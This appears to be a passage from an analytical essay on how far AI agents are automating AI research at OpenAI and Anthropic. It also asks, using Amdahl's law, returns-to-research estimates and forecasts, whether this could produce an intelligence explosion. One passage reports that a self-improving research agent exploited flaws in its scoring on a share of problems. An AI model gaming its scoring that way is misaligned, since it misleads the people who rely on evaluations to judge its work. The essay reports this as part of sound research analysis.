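The low rate for inference code is more surprising. Proponents expect AI to overtake people first at engineering with a clear score, and inference code has one because a computer can easily time it. In tests, models also do well at writing fast kernels. But a kernel is self-contained, while a change to a company's serving software has to work with a lot of existing code and must not break anything for users. So the proponents' prediction fits isolated pieces of engineering better than engineering in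 general.

The broader categories do not match a simple division between engineering and judgement either. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI affirme que ses agents IA peuvent réaliser presque la moitié des missions de recherche*. Analysis includes both plotting the results of twenty runs and working out what they mean, and a researcher might give an agent only the plotting, so the higher success rate for analysis does not show that AI is better at understanding experiments than at writing code.

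OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. This is weak evidence that people still do most of the planning, because the amount of text is a poor measure of planning. A team can spend a month following a one-page plan that is far shorter than the code for a single experiment.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. One was GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Its pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named. Models had helped carry out those ideas.

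Their answers for GPT-6.2 Astra, the November model that met OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, were different. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

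This is some evidence that AI has begun to contribute to the ideas behind its successors, which people who doubt its originality would not have expected. But the evidence is only a few people's recollections. A researcher may forget whether she or the AI came up with an idea during a long conversation, or may prefer to remember it as her own. Improving someone else's idea is also a smaller achievement than choosing the problem.

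The same researchers generally think they have better research judgement than the agents. Some complained of "AI slop", poor work that needs close review before anyone tries it at a larger scale. According to the iXBT article, staff also considered themselves better at choosing promising directions and at assessing code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher claimed to be better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

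Anthropic has tried to measure part of this ability by comparing the next step a person chose during a research session with the step a model would have chosen. The news site gentic.news reports that Claude Opus 4.5's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time in April 2026.

If the comparison is fair, AI has overtaken Anthropic's staff at one part of research judgement, which would seriously weaken the claim that it never will. But choosing a good next step matters less than knowing whether the project is worth continuing. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also started with reasonable ideas, then failed to backtrack when their approach stopped working. Anthropic still considers people better at choosing which problems matter and at recognising a dead end.

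### What Claude writes and what it leads

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared programs in May 2026. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

The share of code that Claude writes is a weaker measure of progress than it might seem. An engineer who used to write 100 lines of useful code a day might still write them, while Claude adds 400 lines of tests and small tools that she would never have bothered to write. Claude's share is then 80%, but she may be only slightly more productive. The share would also be 80% in a laboratory where Claude wrote 80 of an engineer's 100 essential lines and freed most of her day.

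Google reports a lower figure. Its parent company, Alphabet, has said that AI generates 50% of new code at Google, according to Chan and colleagues in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that Google is behind. One company might count every line that a programmer accepts from an autocomplete tool, and another only whole changes written by an agent. Google's programmers also work on many products besides AI. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

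Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more relevant to the question because it covers all of AI R&D. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises. That corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. None of the measured tasks had reached level 5, at which AI works without people.

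Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things. Anthropic estimates the share of all the work that agents do, while OpenAI counts how often agents succeed at the tasks they are given. If researchers gave agents half of their work and the agents completed half of that, the agents would be doing a quarter of the total. The two companies could therefore be at about the same stage.

Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. This allows it to rate far more work than people could read. But a model may miss the kinds of error it tends to make, and so may wrongly judge that Claude could have led a task. If Anthropic also used a newer model for later ratings, some of the rise could come from that model rating more generously. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how serious these problems are.

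### Counting activity

Some of the most striking figures measure how much people use AI, not how much faster their research goes. For example, the typical OpenAI research employee's output from agents rose 124-fold between December 2025 and August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

OpenAI also converts the agents' running time into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a wrong approach adds a full workday to the total. So do eight agents that each spend an hour on the same problem, even if the researcher uses only one of their answers.

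Spending is a slightly better measure, because someone has to decide that the agents are worth the computing power. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of computing power a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from about $600 in mid-August. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. At the median rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000. Even if the agents cost OpenAI much less than that, they are no longer obviously cheap compared with a human engineer, so a comparison at equal cost would be quite different from one at equal time.

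OpenAI attaches caveats to its activity figures. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, but it notes that they also had much more computing power. It warns that the amount of code is hard to interpret, though easy to count. Its figures for "researchers" cover everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

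More code can also create more work for reviewers. At Anthropic, human review of Claude's code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If a team produces three times as many changes but can review only 1.5 times as many, the rest wait, or colleagues approve them without reading them properly.

A more convincing sign is that OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for help less often. Some teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them and spent the time improving its systems. Posts also declined on one of the main internal channels for technical questions, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. This shows only that agents can do one supporting task, but skilled people used to spend time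 on that task, and no one asked fewer questions in order to improve a statistic.

### Feeling faster

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, gentic.news reports. OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's people and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

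In a smaller OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career human engineer who had a 2024 model. This is close to OpenAI's definition of "High" self-improvement ability. But researchers could prefer an agent because it is available at any hour and can do the tedious work, even if they don't get more done with it.

Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 programmers a total of 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they were allowed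 to use it.

The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so its result is weak evidence of whether AI slows people down today. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. In results published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both margins of error included no gain. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, so the trial tended to miss the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

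The first trial still matters because skilled people got even the direction of the effect wrong after working both with and without AI. Anthropic's staff had a harder question, because they had to imagine how much they would have produced without Claude. An error as large as the one METR found would not turn a fourfold gain into a loss. But "four times as much" could include a lot of extra work of little value, such as twenty charts where five would have been enough.

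### Why companies might shade the figures

A company that reports on itself has reasons to exaggerate, because high figures impress investors and possible recruits, and reasons to be modest, because low figures might reassure governments. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI's chief scientist accompanied the September report with an essay calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A reader could take the report as an advertisement or as evidence for his warning.

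Outside review helps if the reviewers can publish what they find. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's work from the inside, but Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. He considers OpenAI the most open of the companies. But the method and raw data are still OpenAI's, and nobody outside the company can rerun its classifier on the same tasks.

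### What an outsider would need

In October 2026 the research institute RAND reviewed what companies had made public. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that AI was already automating significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. A company could have such a system without disclosing it. OpenAI's November report is consistent with RAND's finding, since the researchers who credited Codex with insights were still choosing what to work on.

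Sarma and colleagues also found that companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much AI is speeding up the work.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that could fill such gaps. They argue that no single measure is reliable, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. Five are directly relevant to whether AI is taking over research, though each has an obvious weakness.

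| Measure | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials that compare staff with and without AI | How much faster people finish a task | People may refuse to do some tasks without AI |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work still needs people | Time spent checking AI's work may look like time spent on research |
| Share of research spending that goes on computers instead of people | Whether machines are replacing staff | It also rises when a company buys more chips for training |
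| How a company divides its computing power | How much it devotes to AI-run research | Records may not show who chose an experiment |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has begun to set the direction | A person may approve AI's choices without thinking about them |

Chan and colleagues consider the number of researchers and the division of spending fairly easy for a company to track, while a randomised trial takes considerably more effort. Outsiders could estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources. A company worried that disclosure would help its competitors could report confidentially to a government or an auditor, who might publish only totals for the whole industry.

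The origin of ideas would be harder to establish. OpenAI asked its researchers to recall who proposed each change, but a laboratory could record this when the work begins. After the model is finished, the laboratory could train small versions that each leave out one change and measure how much worse they perform. If AI had proposed two of ten changes, and those two accounted for half of the improvement, a count of ideas would greatly understate AI's contribution. The small versions would give an incomplete answer because some changes help only at full size, and retraining a full-size model ten times would cost far more than most laboratories could justify.

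## Whether doing the tasks adds up to faster AI progress

AI agents can take over more and more of a laboratory's tasks without making its models improve much faster. Building a better model requires a series of steps, from the idea to the finished training run, and some of those steps may take as long as they always did.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job often helps less than people expect. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours of that work ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never run more than five times as fast.

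In general, if a share *p* of the work runs *s* times as fast, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. This gives the following speed-ups.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | None |

A laboratory that has handed 80% of its work to agents ten times as fast as people gains more by handing over another 10% of the total than by making the agents ten times faster again. So if a sceptic says only humans can do some task, it matters a lot how much of the work that task takes up. A task that takes 20% of the time limits the overall speed-up to fivefold, but one that takes 1% limits it to a hundredfold.

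The cap also rises as AI learns more of the tasks. If the share of tasks that people must do halves every year, the cap doubles every year. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion, even though some tasks can't be automated for a time. But they add that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be, or how long they will need people.

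Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but a laboratory can change it. If thinking takes much less time, agents might plan so carefully that the project needs only half of its slow steps. The project would then take 8 + 10 = 18 hours and run 5.6 times as fast, which is above the limit for the original work.

The same arithmetic applies to the technology that AI improves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, and so to cause "growth spurts" that later stall. If training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total cost can never fall below half of what it was. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, a kernel that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

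In ordinary software development, large gains in coding can lead to much smaller gains in finished software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. By Amdahl's formula, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work of a release and nothing else changed. This estimate is rough, because 180% is the top of their range and some of the extra activity may have been worthless. Unlike most software companies, an AI laboratory can benefit from its own improvements without waiting for customers to want them.

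OpenAI expects a similar loss in its own research. It says bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from growing as fast as its measures of activity. Some of the time agents save also goes to work that isn't meant to make models more capable. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff moved into that work.

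### Experiments need computers

The bottleneck researchers discuss most is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models. The rest went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If a laboratory had ten times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher could run only a tenth as many experiments.

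Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so researchers must matter a lot. That is true, but losing researchers can slow progress much more than adding them speeds it up. If a project is half thinking and half waiting for computers, thinking ten times as slowly makes it take 5.5 times as long, while thinking ten times as fast makes it only 1.8 times as fast.

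Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but whether a laboratory can then run more useful experiments depends on how large they have to be. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least 1% of the size of the best model's training run, and a laboratory's chips can handle 1,000 such experiments a year. If researchers double the efficiency of training, the old experiments need half as much computing power. But the laboratory also uses the improvement to train a best model that is, in effect, twice as large, so a useful experiment has to be twice as large too. The laboratory can still run only 1,000 useful experiments a year, even though it may have twice as many AI researchers available to run them.

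According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in this way. It isn't clear that they do. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions. AI researchers could also choose methods that need fewer experiments, or find improvements by reasoning about the code. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this by estimating how easily laboratories can replace computing power with labour, but their findings were inconclusive.

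Some of the best ideas in AI work well only at large scale, which supports the pessimists. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers have a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they don't. Someone who tested it only on small models might have thrown it away. If most good ideas are like this, then progress in software has depended on the growth of computing power and would slow down if that growth stopped. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found ideas suited to large scale because they were looking for them. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different ones.

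Waiting time could be a bottleneck even with unlimited chips. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a laboratory that runs them one after another gets at most four generations a year, however clever its researchers are, though each generation could bring a larger improvement than the one before. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, reply that more efficient training would also let a laboratory reach a given level of ability in less time. Developers can also keep improving a finished model with further training instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan, Winter and colleagues think these workarounds are real but say that nobody knows how much they would help.

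Data might run short as well, because internet text is growing too slowly to support the present pace beyond 2028. The shortage matters less in mathematics and coding, where models now learn largely from their own checked attempts, than in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may take a real experiment. An explosion could therefore start in AI research while many other abilities lag.

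### Whether each doubling comes sooner

Eth and Davidson distinguish two effects that could follow if AI gets past all these bottlenecks and does all of AI research. Progress would first speed up, because a company could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Whether it would then keep getting faster depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Economists measure this with the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort to date doubles.

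1. To double efficiency once, researchers must multiply total effort by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>.
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new work as the doubling before it. That is about 1.8 times as much if *r* is 1.2, and 2.4 times as much if *r* is 0.8.
3. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The workforce doubles.
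4. The time needed is the amount of work divided by the size of the workforce. So each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

If *r* is above 1, this number is below 1 and progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. The next table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | First three doublings, in months | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
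| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r* = 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17 | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| *r* = 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 12 months | 10 years |
| *r* = 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |

This is why being slightly better than people is not enough for an intelligence explosion. In the first row, AI does all the research, and every generation may be better than any human researcher. The third step of Good's argument always holds, because each machine designs a better one, but the fourth step fails because each improvement takes longer than the last.

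A larger advantage over people would not change that. If AI researchers did ten times as much work as the human staff they replaced, the first doubling of software efficiency would take 1.2 months instead of 12. With *r* at 0.8, the next two would take 1.4 and 1.7 months, and each later doubling would take longer than the one before. Even so, progress would stay faster than one doubling a year until software had become about 10,000 times as efficient, nearly five years later. Governments might find this period almost as hard to deal with as an explosion.

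The acceleration can't last for ever either. If *r* stayed at 1.2, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine years. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually drop below 1, as computing reaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run an image-recognition program of fixed quality fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If total research effort doubled every 18 months, for example, *r* would be 18/15, or 1.2. After looking at several areas of computing, Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved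 faster than research effort has grown, so *r* is probably above 1.

Later estimates suggest the same thing, but with wide margins of error. Anson Ho and Whitfill studied three areas of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down.

Chan, Winter and colleagues used the averages of these estimates to work out how fast an explosion might be. They assumed that AI had taken over all research and that the first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, roughly today's pace. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as now.

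That result depends partly on how much discovery speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. The simple derivation above assumes that doubling the researchers doubles the rate of discovery. In the averages that Chan, Winter and colleagues used, it multiplies the rate by about 2.6. This is surprising, because researchers duplicate each other's work, so one would expect the rate to less than double. If doubling the researchers multiplied the rate by only 1.6, with *r* and the first doubling unchanged, progress would take about two years and eight months to become ten times as fast. That would still be an explosion, but there would be almost twice as long to prepare.

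Chan, Winter and colleagues list many other reasons to distrust the estimates. The most serious is that computing power grew very fast during the years the data cover. Some gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from larger computers, in which case *r* would be lower for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill's measure of research effort is also crude, because it counts the people who had published papers in each area and leaves out anyone who contributed from a neighbouring one. Finally, the data measure how efficiently developers can *train* a model of a given quality, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can *use* one.

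Some errors probably go the other way. Most estimates ignore improvements in the later stages of training and in the tools around an AI model. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers, but one very good researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. But economists have tested the models behind these estimates mostly on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so they may not hold for a workforce that could grow a hundredfold.

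### Agents that improve research agents

Small experiments can test the loop directly. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent repeatedly rewrite the code of a second agent that solved AI engineering problems, such as training a model to make accurate predictions. The language models inside both agents stayed the same. The first agent changed only the surrounding code that controls what the second agent tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its work.

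After each rewrite, the researchers ran the new version on a set of tasks with a fixed budget and graded its solutions on data it had not seen. They kept the rewrite only if it beat the best version so far. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed another agent over two years, which scored 0.749. Two more runs of the system kept two and four rewrites.

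The changes were sensible. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far and easily got stuck. The final version kept several approaches going, and every five steps it tried a different approach on its best solution. It also stopped rereading its entire history before each step. On four outside benchmarks, this made its instructions to the language model 7 to 50 times shorter, which left money for more attempts. It did at least as well as the company's own agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, which was nothing like the tasks used for selection. It also exploited flaws in its scoring on 32% of a separate set of problems instead of 55%.

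Some of the rise in the grade may come from a repair in the final version to one task's scoring program, which had crashed whenever a single test case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it could raise the grade without making the agent a better researcher. The outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of improvement than the grade.

None of this shows that the gains compound. In the eight-day run, Weco AI's agent did all the rewriting, so the improved agents never worked on improving themselves. The seven successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign that they were getting easier to find.

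Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test" for compounding. They took the best version from the first 50 steps and let it rewrite its own code for another 50, then had Weco AI's agent rewrite the same code for comparison. Over three runs each, the average grade was 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for Weco AI's. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

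So an agent can improve research agents about as well as a good human-designed agent can, at least on tasks with a score. An intelligence explosion would require it to do better than the human-designed agent, and its successor to do better still. Keeping the language models fixed also limited these gains. A laboratory could gain more by letting agents retrain the models too, but each round would take far longer than a couple of hours.

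### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

AI progress can speed itself up even if AI does only part of the research, as long as each improvement speeds up research enough to produce the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much speedup is enough. They ask when AI would become "self-sustaining", meaning that progress would accelerate even if the laboratories stopped adding people and computing power.

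They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, the same as doubling the computing power used for training. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. (They count computing power as well as people among the inputs, so their figure is not directly comparable with the estimates of *r* above.) For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double the laboratory's research effort, which means raising it by about 15% for each point.

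The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model when it introduced its coding agent in February 2025. At that time it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%. At 15% a point, the staff would be more than nine times as productive.

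Even 9% is probably too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and a programmer's productivity is only part of what research needs. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean a gain of 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, an estimate that covers only the first stage of training. They also cite an estimate of ten times a year for all stages together. If their formula used that number instead, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the 9% would be high enough. On their figures, AI progress most likely does not yet sustain itself, but a different reasonable estimate could reverse that conclusion.

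They expect the gain per point to grow, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. That suggests that its researchers find the agents much more useful than before. It also means that the company is putting a lot more into research, so if its models keep improving at the old pace, it is getting less progress per unit of effort.

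There is also a slower loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make better AI possible. This could speed up progress even if software research had poor returns. But chips need factories and power stations, and people can refuse to have data centres near them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that companies cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

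### The pace so far

If AI were already speeding up its own development substantially, models should be improving at an increasing rate. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

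The second figure covers a later period, so it could be a sign of acceleration, but a weak one. The two versions may differ in more than their dates, and the gap of 2.4 points a year is small compared with the uncertainty about any one model's score. For example, Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from about 133 to 138.

A straight line on this index still means very fast progress, because each point multiplies computing power by the same factor. Ordinary growth in computing power and software efficiency is enough to explain the recorded pace, even if AI has not sped up the research. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and if software efficiency also triples each year, the two together should add about 16 to 18 points a year.

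Epoch AI estimates that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies began training "reasoning" models to work through problems step by step. Agents could do very little research then, so people deserve most of the credit. One good idea can therefore nearly double the pace, so a future acceleration would not by itself prove that AI had caused it. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where answers are hard to check.

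Anthropic has likewise reported no sustained AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress. But a doubling would be a large increase, from 14 points a year to 28 on Epoch AI's index. A laboratory could become 30% or 40% faster for some time before anyone could distinguish that from luck.

Naam goes further and sees no sign of an explosion. In September he read OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures make that reading harder to defend, even given the doubts about comparing them with earlier ones. But his point that agents have become reliable much more slowly still holds, and reliability may matter more for the pace of research because people have to find and fix the agents' mistakes.

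### What forecasters expect

Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would need. They think newer systems are probably getting close, and that AI will do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They report that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to complete several-month research projects by mid-2028.

Those extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed trend. METR estimated in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. If horizons keep doubling every three months, as they have recently, 16 hours would grow to more than three years of full-time work by June 2028. If they double every four months, it would grow to about nine months, and if they return to the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would reach only about five weeks.

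Forecasters are just as divided. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people slow development down. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped write the paper with Chan and Winter, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with the best forecasting records), gets much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. An earlier study, which METR published in August 2025, was more directly about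 acceleration. Experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of "effective compute", which combines computing power and software efficiency, would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

The forecasts differ partly because the questions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition of general intelligence, which requires AI to outdo nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Someone could therefore believe both that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and that general intelligence will not arrive until 2050, but they would have to think that *r* is low, that chips and experiments will slow progress, or that the gains will stay in fields where a computer can check the answer. Those who expect an explosion have to reject all three claims.
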